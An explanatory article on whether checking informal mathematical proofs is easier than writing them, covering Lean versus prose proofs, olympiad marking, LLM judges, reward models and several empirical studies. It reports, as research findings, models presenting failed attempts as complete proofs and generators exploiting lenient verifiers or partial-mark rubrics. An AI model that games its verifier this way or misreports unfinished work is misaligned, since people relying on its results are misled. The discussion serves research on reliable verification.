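# The generation-verification gap in natural-language theorem proving, and whether it holds for informal proofs

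## Written proofs, formal proofs and how models are trained to prove

Natural-language theorem proving is the task of writing mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, as mathematicians do in journals and students do in exams. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this. Someone still has to check each proof, and most people assume that checking a proof is easier than finding one. AI researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. Some of them rely on this gap to train models. A generator writes proofs, a verifier grades them, and the grades guide the generator's training. The generator and the verifier may be two models or one model in two roles.

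Proofs in a formal computer language can be checked mechanically, but checking a proof in prose takes reading and judgment, and it is much less clear that the assumption holds there.

### The same theorem in prose and in Lean

The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. An informal proof takes a few lines:

> Suppose √2 = a/b, a fraction in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Put a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too. So 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

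Most mathematicians would accept this proof without a second look, filling in several steps themselves. The proof omits the reason a number is even whenever its square is, for example, because every trained reader knows it. Informal proofs typically leave such routine steps to the reader.

A formal proof leaves no steps out, because a program checks it. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, that program is a small core called the kernel, which only checks proofs. *Number Theory*, a chapter of the online textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, shows what must be added to prove the theorem about √2 in Lean. The remark about even squares becomes a separate lemma, which rests on the fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Cancelling a 2 from both sides requires the fact that 2 is not zero. The final contradiction must be spelled out in full: 2 divides both numbers, so 2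 divides their greatest common divisor, which is 1, but 2 does not divide 1.

Even then, the chapter has only shown that m² ≠ 2n² for natural numbers m and n with no common factor, which doesn't mention √2. Lean treats natural numbers, integers, fractions and real numbers as separate types, and converting between them takes further work that no prose proof would mention.

The same chapter gives a short prose proof that there are infinitely many primes: take any prime factor p of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If p is less than n, it divides n!, so it divides 1, which is absurd; hence p is greater than n. The proof accidentally omits the case where p equals n. The gap is harmless, since n also divides n!, and many readers will fill it without noticing. In Lean the proof must cover this case, because the negation of "greater than n" is "less than or equal to n".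 The formal version also needs a proof that a natural number other than 0 and 1 is at least 2. The textbook gives several ways to prove this and notes that such trivial statements are often "among the most annoying to formalize".

Acceptance by the kernel is strong evidence that a formal statement has a valid proof, but it doesn't show that the statement means what was intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats these as separate questions. If a theorem is translated badly, a flawless proof of the formal statement proves the wrong theorem, and a person has to catch that. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which might exploit bugs in the system. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in an isolated environment and comparing its statement with a trusted copy. These risks are real but much narrower than those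 of a prose proof, where the mistake may be in any sentence.

### Olympiad problems and marks out of seven

Much of the evidence on AI-written proofs comes from olympiads, contests for school students in which every solution is a written argument. The problems need little advanced knowledge but a lot of ingenuity. Olympiads also have a long tradition of marking, which is a large part of their appeal to AI researchers.

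Under the *General Regulations* (2025) of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants sit two four-and-a-half-hour papers of three problems each. Every solution receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The leaders of the contestant's team and coordinators from the host country assess it independently, the leaders using an approved marking scheme, and then meet to agree on a score. A jury decides any remaining disputes. So even with a marking scheme, graders are expected to disagree about some proofs.

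The marks mostly fall near the ends of the 0-to-7 scale, so half a solution usually doesn't earn 3 or 4. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), a guide for markers of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), separates papers that essentially solve the problem, worth 5 to 7, from those that don't, worth 0 to 2. To keep to these ranges, markers don't simply add points for each part. If a problem has two halves, either half alone may earn 2 points and both together 7, which markers write as "2 + 2 = 7". This is meant to keep a contestant's total at roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Otherwise someone who has solved nothing could collect enough partial marks across several problems to overtake someone who has solved one completely.

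The pattern is clear at the ELMO (2026), a contest at the US olympiad training camp. Its 37 contestants received 222 marks, including 73 zeros, 73 sevens and nine threes, but no fours or fives. The pattern is weaker at the IMO. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) for Australia, 29 of the 36 marks are 0, 1 or 7, but there are also two fours and two fives. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), complained that IMO marking schemes increasingly just add up partial marks, which rewards contestants for hunting for easy points instead of solving problems. A model trained on marks is rewarded in the same way and has far more attempts to find the easy points.

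Because marks cluster, researchers can use coarse labels without losing much. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), which presents a set of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, reduces the scale to four values: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for none. Other datasets record only "correct" or "incorrect". Even with coarse labels, markers still face a difficult decision at the top of the scale. They must decide whether a missing step is routine detail omitted for the reader's sake, a small slip, or the whole difficulty of the problem.

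### Rewarding the right answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This doesn't require showing the model a good solution. When no simple rule can compute the reward, developers use another model, called a reward model, to assign it. In either case, the model being trained learns to write whatever scores well, which is good mathematics only to the extent that the reward measures mathematical quality.

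Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark an attempt by comparing two numbers. Blind guesses are rarely right, so an attempt that reaches the correct number usually includes some correct reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding language models for correct final answers raised their results on AIME and a similar contest, HMMT, from poor to nearly perfect in a single year.

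Answers that aren't plain numbers are only slightly harder to check. A language model can recognise that "All real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same answer, which a simple text comparison would miss. When Luong and colleagues compared such an answer-matcher with human markers on 800 solutions, the two disagreed on nine.

The method fails for proofs for two reasons. The first is that a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning, or on hardly any. A 2021 USEMO problem asks for all whole numbers n ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. The answers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32, and a short computer search finds them all. But the search can't show that the list is complete, which is the actual problem. A final-answer reward would give the correct list full marks, while the marking scheme that Chen reproduces gives it 0 points on its own.

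The other reason is that many theorems have no final answer to match. The problem "Prove that √2 is irrational" already contains the conclusion, so good and bad attempts will all end with the same line, and comparing that line cannot distinguish them.

A model can reach the right answer without a valid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had expert judges read the arguments behind correct final answers to recent contest problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on final answers but differed on proofs. The paper reports that "only 59.5%" of o3's answers contained a correct proof, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of o3's correct answers or of all the problems. It also reports a drop of almost 30% from o3's final-answer accuracy, which fits a share of all the problems better. On that reading, roughly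 a third of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only 8%. These are 2025 models and the percentages will have dated, but the comparison still shows that a reward based only on final answers would have scored o3 and Gemini almost equally.

The DeepMind benchmarks show a wider gap, but it is harder to interpret. xAI's Grok 4 scored 73.1% on short-answer olympiad problems and 18.6% on the advanced set of proof problems. The advanced set contains different problems, up to the hardest IMO level, so some of the gap is due to difficulty. The comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues is cleaner because it holds the problems fixed.

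Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the same team analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. The rest were presented as proofs, so a training system can't rely on the generator to flag its own failures.

### A model as the judge

If checking the final answer isn't enough, a grader has to score the argument itself. Luong and colleagues still treat grading by human experts as the gold standard, but experts are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt.

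The kernel can check any number of attempts at a formal proof for very little money, but getting models to write formal proofs has been difficult. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83% of the problems they evaluated, while the best formal prover in their comparison solved less than 19% of the benchmark. These results are from 2025, when the field was changing quickly. They mention that another system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50% with a more elaborate method, involving repeated attempts and tools, that their prose provers did not use. Formal provers were catching up, but a lab that wanted to train on the kind of proof its models wrote best needed a way to score prose.

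Researchers therefore use language models as judges. They give a model the problem, the proof and marking instructions, and ask for a verdict. Sometimes they also provide a reference solution or a marking scheme. Checking without either is called reference-free, and it is the only kind available for a problem that nobody has solved. Luong and colleagues call the automatic marking of informal proofs "highly intricate", and they used human markers for their main results even though they had built an automatic marker.

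A judge can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is a flawed proof judged correct; a false rejection is a correct proof judged flawed. (Papers disagree on the usual statistical names. Shao and colleagues call a false acceptance a false positive, while papers that treat finding an error as the positive result call it a false negative.) Suppose a verifier reads 200 proofs, of which 40 are correct. The counts are invented:

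| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 36 | 4 (false rejections) | 40 |
| Flawed proofs | 48 (false acceptances) | 112 | 160 |

The verifier judges 148 of the 200 proofs correctly, an accuracy of 74%. A verifier that rejected every proof would be useless, but its accuracy would be 80%, because 160 of the proofs are flawed. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The first verifier accepts 90% of the correct proofs and rejects 70% of the flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. The verifier that rejects everything gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%, the same as random guessing.

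Balanced accuracy can also make a verifier look better than it is. This one accepts nine in ten correct proofs and rejects most flawed ones, yet 48 of the 84 proofs it accepts are flawed. If its verdicts served as rewards, most of the rewards would go to flawed proofs. When correct proofs are rare, as they are on hard problems, even a modest rate of false acceptance can let through more flawed proofs than correct ones. False rejections withhold the reward from correct proofs, which slows training and may teach the generator to avoid unusual but valid arguments.

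Labs use models to verify written proofs anyway. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained their prover, DeepSeekMath-V2, with a verifier's scores as its reward, and others use verifiers to choose the best of several finished proofs. Both uses depend on whether a model can judge written proofs well enough.

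## What "generation-verification gap" means

Shao and colleagues use the phrase in two ways. They say that the "lack of a generation-verification gap" holds back natural-language theorem proving, because models were poor judges of proofs and often passed ones with obvious flaws. They also set out to "maintain" the gap as their prover improves, which is a claim about the state of a training run. Other researchers use the phrase for a fact about computation, or for a gain they measure after filtering a model's answers. Any of these claims can hold where another fails. Four senses cover most uses:

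- Cost: checking a proposed solution takes less computation than finding one. This is a property of a kind of problem, whoever solves it.
- Accuracy: a model judges solutions better than it writes them. This is a property of one model on one set of problems.
- Usefulness: filtering or reweighting a model's outputs by its own verdicts improves them on average. The verdicts can also come from a second model, so this is a property of a generator and a verifier together.
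- Training: the verifier can still find the faults in what the current generator writes. This can be true early in training and false later.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) also point out that the phrase covers several phenomena, but they sort them by subject into factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. Proofs would presumably count as computational. They say researchers can measure outcomes in that class cleanly against the truth, which describes proofs in Lean better than proofs in prose.

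In its oldest sense, the generation-verification gap means that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two primes, but finding the primes may take a computer years. It is less certain that checking a prose proof takes less work than writing one, because the reader may have to work out the missing steps. Even where checking does take less work, a particular language model may be bad at it.

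### The baseline problem

Comparing how often a model proves a theorem with how often it judges a proof correctly is an imperfect test of the accuracy sense, because the two percentages have different chance baselines. A model choosing between "valid" and "flawed" will often be right by luck, but it will essentially never produce a proof by guessing.

Suppose a model writes valid proofs 30% of the time. As a verifier, it accepts 80% of valid proofs and rejects 70% of flawed ones. Out of 100 of its proofs, it correctly accepts 24 and correctly rejects 49, so it is 73% accurate. Comparing that with 30% exaggerates the gap, because a verifier that rejects everything would be 70% accurate. The table adds a harder set of problems, on which only 5% of the proofs are valid.

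| Share of proofs that are valid | Verifier | Accuracy | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Accepts 80% of valid, rejects 70% of flawed | 73% | 53% |
| 30% | Rejects everything | 70% | Accepts none |
| 5% | Accepts 80% of valid, rejects 70% of flawed | 70.5% | 12% |
| 5% | Rejects everything | 95% | Accepts none |

The verifier tells valid proofs from flawed ones equally well in both cases, but about seven in eight of the proofs it accepts on the harder problems are flawed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models write answer keys and test suites, gives the general formula. If a share b of the candidates is valid, and the verifier accepts a share T of the valid ones and F of the flawed ones, the valid share of what it accepts is bT / (bT + (1 − b)F). This falls towards zero as b does. Researchers often test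 verifiers on sets that are half valid and half flawed, where the problem doesn't show up.

Davidson and colleagues correct for luck by subtracting, from the verifier's score, the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. With this correction, the verifier above scores 3 points on the easier set and −24.5 on the harder one. But the negative score is misleading too, because choosing from the proofs the verifier accepts still raises the chance of getting a valid one from 5% to 12%.

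How good a judge looks also depends on the choice of flawed examples. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France will reject "Banana" far more easily than "London", so almost any judge can look good if the wrong answers are obvious enough.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, three models each judged their own solutions. For all three, the share of steps on which the model's judgment matched the human annotators' was higher than the share of steps that were correct. But a judge that called every step correct would match the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows that the models judged better than this baseline, which isn't very demanding.

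### Measuring whether the verdicts help

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference in the quality of a model's outputs before and after applying the verifier's verdicts. This definition avoids comparing two unlike percentages.

Let f be the generator and g the verifier. Let u(x, y) be the true quality of response y to problem x, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let J(f) be the average quality of f's responses. The verifier gives each response a score û_g(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for responses that pass a threshold and 0 for the rest. The reweighted generator, f[w(û_g)], produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. Then

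> gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Their example is a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator gives five answers, three of them right, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The verifier's own verdicts are right on three of the five answers, also 60%, so the example has a gap in the usefulness sense but not in the accuracy sense.

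A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement and averages over problems:

> gap_rel(f, g) = average over x of (quality after − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before)

In the babysitting example this is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%.

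For a single problem, the gap equals the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight, so it is positive whenever the verifier tends to give better responses more weight. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the verifier only has to accept a larger share of the valid proofs than of the flawed ones, which means a balanced accuracy above 50%. The verifier in the table meets this condition, and its gap is 23 points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones.

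But the verifier has to meet this threshold within each problem. If 90% of attempts succeed on one problem and 10% succeed on another, a verifier that accepts every attempt at the first and rejects every attempt at the second has a balanced accuracy of 90% overall. Yet it doesn't help choose between attempts at the same problem.

Some authors use the phrase for nearly the opposite quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as Pass@K minus the success rate. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is correct, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a correct attempt. A large gap is undesirable under this definition because it means the generator found correct answers that the verifier failed to pick.

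Suppose the model in the table makes ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 30% chance of being valid. At least one will be valid 97% of the time, and a random choice among the accepted attempts will be valid 53% of the time. The gain over a single attempt is 23 points and the shortfall from a perfect choice is 44, which add up to the 67 points between a single attempt and a perfect choice among ten. A better verifier increases the gain, which Song and colleagues measure, and reduces the shortfall, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses "verification gap" for a shortfall too, namely the lack, outside formal domains, of verifiers that are sound, easy to run and hard for a generator to exploit.

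### What the measurements found

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no further training as assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each problem, they sampled 128 responses and one verdict on each. Their main tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, which is harder. They counted a response as correct if its final answer was correct, so the experiments don't directly measure how well models judge proofs.

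The smallest models could solve some of the problems, but under nearly every verification method they gained nothing from checking their own answers. For larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the verifier reasoned in writing before giving a score. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

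They also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

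A stronger verifier helps every generator more, but a given verifier mostly helps less as the generator gets stronger. The smallest verifier makes the largest generator worse. The benefit shrinks partly because strong generators have less room to improve, and partly because their mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how hard the mistakes are to spot separately across 15 models, again on problems with checkable answers. As generators got stronger, verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of their wrong answers.

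Zhou and colleagues also found cases where a better verifier was hardly more useful. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o helped little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B because neither helped much. Similarly, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models that solved more problems were generally more accurate verifiers, but self-verification gave little gain on any task. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and a verifier from another model family often helped more. The study also suggests that self-verification becomes less effective as models get stronger. This seems to conflict with the rising relative gap in *Mind the Gap*, though Song and colleagues used only base models and found no such rise in the absolute gap.

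Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, are more pessimistic still. They had models choose the best of several of their own answers, and compared that choice with a random pick. In 54 of 56 experiments, they found no statistically significant advantage for the model's choice. These results don't rule out a small advantage. On GSM8K, Llama-2 70B improved from 44.0% to 46.2%, which was not statistically significant, while Song and colleagues report gaps of 3.4 and 4.9 points for that model on the same task. The selection methods differ, but the effect sizes in the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest.

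### Tasks with no gap, or a reversed one

Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a question has little basis for checking one. Qwen-2 models correctly answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and filtering the answers by the models' own verdicts improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

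Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a gap for facts. When they trained models on invented facts, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern on real basketball results from around 2013: it produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These results are compatible with the trivia result because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had models filter their own, and a model's own wrong answers are likely to be the ones it rates most plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that the gap closes once a model has seen a fact often enough.

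Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding one, yet not help a model improve its answers. For example, solving generalised sudoku is believed to take vastly more computation than checking a finished grid. But when Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models improved by checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models didn't improve because they couldn't check solutions reliably.

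*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversed gap in programming, with models worse at showing that a program is wrong than at writing a correct one. The researchers collected 324 incorrect programs from the contest site Codeforces and asked models to produce an input on which each program fails. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on about 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implies that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Giving the model a correct solution to compare with barely helped.

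Requiring a counterexample removes the baseline problem, since a model can't succeed by calling every program wrong, but it also makes the task much harder than giving a verdict. The result shows that a model able to solve a problem may still fail to find the fault in someone else's nearly correct solution, which is close to what a proof-checker has to do. It doesn't show that o3-mini was worse at judging ordinary programs than at writing them, because the researchers deliberately chose subtle errors, favouring programs that had passed all the official tests before another contestant broke them. The models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones.

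Even within one task, whether models are better at generating or verifying can depend on what counts as generating. Chen and colleagues gave models a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were better at judging whether a single word fits the rule than at listing every word that fits. But when asked to write the rule as a short program, the same models were nearly perfect, and did better than when judging words one by one.

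*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) predicts that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person will be better at understanding it. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was better than people at generating answers but worse than people at choosing between them. Researchers often cite the paper as evidence that models generate better than they judge, but a model can fit this pattern and still choose better than it generates. In the paper's image experiments, the systems that chose between pictures were more accurate than the systems that drew them, but less accurate than people. A more worrying result for verification is that GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, but a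 strong prover's flawed proofs are also wrong in subtle ways.

### A gap that training can close

In the training sense, the gap can change over time. A verifier may be useful at the start of training and useless by the end, because the generator it judges keeps changing. In the table of Qwen-2 models, moving down a column shows roughly what happens to a fixed verifier as its generator improves. Training makes the verifier's task harder than the table suggests, because it also pushes the generator towards whatever the verifier accepts. By maintaining the gap, Shao and colleagues mean improving the verifier with newly labelled proofs that are hard to check, so that it keeps up with the generator.

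Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers those models had accepted as correct. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a question, the 7B model became less likely to produce at least one correct answer, possibly because it had rejected correct answers that were rare.

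*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why a generation-verification gap might help training. Developers commonly train a reward model on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then use reinforcement learning to train a generator against the reward model. They could instead train the generator directly on the judgements. Using a reward model adds no information to the judgements, and Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same generator under idealised conditions. Yet in their experiments on summarising text, as in earlier comparisons, training with a reward model worked better.

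Their preferred explanation is that a good verifier can be simpler than a good generator, and so can be learned from fewer examples. Once training has found a simple verifier, reinforcement learning only has to search among generators that score well under it, a much smaller set. This is close to the cost sense, except that the saving is in data instead of computation. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the generator picked the generator's best summaries about as well as one of the same size.

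If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when verifying is no simpler than generating. To test this, they first made generation easy by asking for two-word summaries, and the advantage was about 1% at most. They then made verification hard by scoring each summary on its word overlap with a particular human-written one, and there was no advantage. A verifier for that score has to know the human summary, so verifying is no simpler than writing that summary out.

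Both results fit the hypothesis, but they come from small models on one kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute it. If the hypothesis is right, training a prover against a verifier should help to the extent that judging proofs is easier to learn than writing them. A verifier that had to reconstruct the missing parts of a proof before judging them would face much the same difficulty as the verifier that had to know the human summary.

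## Why checking a written proof can require proving

The belief that checking is easier than finding has its firmest basis in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) appeal to it in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* to explain why one model might sensibly both write and grade olympiad proofs. They describe grading a proof as checking that each line follows from earlier ones. This seems easier than finding the proof, and they call the conjecture P ≠ NP the formal version of that intuition. The conjecture supports a gap between checking and finding for formal proofs, but it gives much less support for one in prose proofs, where the reader must often supply an argument to show that a line follows from earlier ones.

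### What P ≠ NP implies about proofs

In the simplest formal systems, a proof is a list of lines, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. A program can check the lines one at a time in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence.

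Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most L symbols is a problem in NP when time is measured against L and the length of the statement, because a proposed proof can be checked in polynomial time. The problem is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP.

The reason involves satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. If such an assignment exists, writing it down and evaluating the formula gives a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. If none exists, the statement "this formula is satisfiable" is false, so a sound system contains no proof of it. Anyone who could quickly tell which statements have short proofs could therefore quickly solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

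If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no program can find a proof in polynomial time for every statement, so finding proofs is harder than checking them in the worst case.

This claim is about how much work checking takes, not how accurately a model does it. The small Qwen models made mistakes when checking finished sudoku grids, even though they had a way to do it that takes very little work.

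P ≠ NP is also a claim about worst cases and about how running time grows as statements get longer. It could be true even if no mathematician would ever care about any of the hard statements. Olympiad problems are a very unusual sample, since the organisers pick them to have proofs that a good student can find in an hour or two. The conjecture also implies little about the size of the gap. Many researchers used to assume the stronger exponential time hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved it with a faster algorithm, which the Czech news site Root.cz describes in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open, but the difference between the time needed to solve 3-SAT and the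 time needed to check a solution is smaller than most researchers had thought.

The most important restriction here is that the argument covers only formal proofs. It compares the time needed to check a proof with the proof's length, assuming that every step is written out. Even some formal systems allow proofs to leave out steps. Lean accepts steps that tell the kernel to carry out a computation, so a one-line proof can take a very long time to check. Informal proofs leave out far more than computations.

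### The steps a proof leaves out

When a line of an informal proof follows from earlier ones, a derivation exists, but the author usually hasn't written it down. To confirm the line, the reader has to find a derivation, a kind of search that is hard according to the complexity argument. The difficulty depends on the number of elementary inferences between one written line and the next.

Suppose a theorem has a derivation of 60 elementary inferences, and a reader searching blindly has ten possible moves at each step. The number of sequences the reader may have to try then depends heavily on how much of the derivation the author writes down.

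| What the author writes | Leaps to check | Sequences to try per leap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every inference | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Every third inference | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Every tenth inference | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Only the theorem | 1 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

Doubling the number of leaps doubles the work of checking, but adding one inference to a leap multiplies it by ten. The last row is a "proof" that consists only of the sentence "The theorem is obvious." If the theorem is true, nothing in this proof is false, but to confirm its only step, a reader has to prove the theorem.

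Trained readers recognise many gaps in a proof as cases of a known lemma, rather than searching blindly for the missing steps. The same gap may therefore take a specialist one step and a student thirty. This is why markers accept short proofs, but it also means that whether a step is routine depends partly on the reader. A verifier weaker than the generator may have difficulty checking steps that the generator skipped because they were easy for it.

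The length of a passage in a proof is a poor guide to its difficulty. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's AI-written proofs covers standard set-up at length, then introduces its main technical idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Yuen regards this as characteristic of ChatGPT's proofs. A reader who judged difficulty by the amount of explanation would spend most of their effort on the set-up.

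Rejecting a long proof also takes less work than accepting it, provided the reader can find a fault and knows that it is one. The reader can stop after finding one real fault, but has to be satisfied with every step before accepting the proof.

When a proof makes a leap, a reader may find a derivation, which shows that the step is valid, or a counterexample, which shows that it isn't. Very often they find neither. A verifier that rejects every step it can't derive will reject valid steps that are too hard for it to prove. If it instead accepts every step it can't refute, it will accept some invalid ones, and a generator can exploit this by skipping the difficult parts of a proof in large leaps.

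Dang and colleagues argue that even if grading is easier than proving, this only supports verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", not partial scores. A grader that can't solve the problem may notice a gap but can't tell whether one more line would fix it or whether it can't be fixed, so it has no sound basis for deciding how many points to deduct. A new idea that brings the proof closer to success can even lower its score, because the grader sees new difficulties.

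### A short proof with a false step

The problem is to prove that no whole number n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1.

> Suppose n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. Since 2ⁿ − 1 is odd, n is odd. Let p be a prime factor of n. Then p divides 2ⁿ − 1, and by Fermat's little theorem p also divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1. Since p − 1 is smaller than p, it has no factor in common with n except 1. So p divides 2¹ − 1 = 1, which is impossible.

The theorem is true and most of the proof is fine, but the final sentence skips a large, valid step. If n and p − 1 have no common factor, there are positive whole numbers u and v with un = v(p − 1) + 1. When divided by p, 2^(un) leaves remainder 1 and 2^(v(p − 1) + 1) leaves the same remainder as 2, so p divides 2 − 1. Olympiad contestants know this trick and markers would let them omit it, but a reader who doesn't know it has to invent it to check the proof.

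The sentence before it is wrong. If n = 21 and p = 7, then p − 1 = 6, which shares the factor 3 with n. But the claim holds for every odd n from 3 to 19, so a reader who tries a few small cases will probably be reassured. The reason given also sounds right because it is close to a correct one. If p is the *smallest* prime factor of n, then any prime dividing p − 1 is smaller than p and can't divide n.

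So the repair takes one word, but choosing the smallest prime is the main idea of the standard proof, which makes it hard to say whether the mistake is a slip or a serious gap. A marker who knows that proof can at least see what is missing, but a reference-free verifier has to find the repair before it can judge how much the mistake matters.

Any checker that tests a step by looking for a derivation faces a further difficulty. The proof starts by assuming that some n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. No such n exists, so every statement follows logically from this assumption, including the bad step. A checker strong enough to prove the theorem correctly could derive the step from the resulting contradiction and pass it without noticing that the author's reason for it is wrong. To catch the mistake, the checker has to judge the reason given as well as the claim.

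### Writing the steps out in prose

The natural reply to the problem of omitted steps is to put them back before checking. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to do this without leaving ordinary language. Their method keeps the prose but borrows the organisation of a formal proof:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and the modules must not depend on one another in a circle. The model can also compare its version with the original and correct any discrepancies.
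2. The model checks each module in a separate call, which the paper calls block verification. It sees the module, any premises inherited from the surrounding part of the proof, and the statements of other modules that this one uses. It assumes that those other modules are correct.
3. A further call collects the complaints, sets aside those that don't matter under a chosen standard of strictness, and gives a verdict.
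4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it. This rule is known as pessimistic verification.

Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with a flawed solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An earlier part of the solution proves that a certain set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long solution, the two statements are far apart and easy to confuse. Block verification puts them next to each other, and the checker in this example caught the error.

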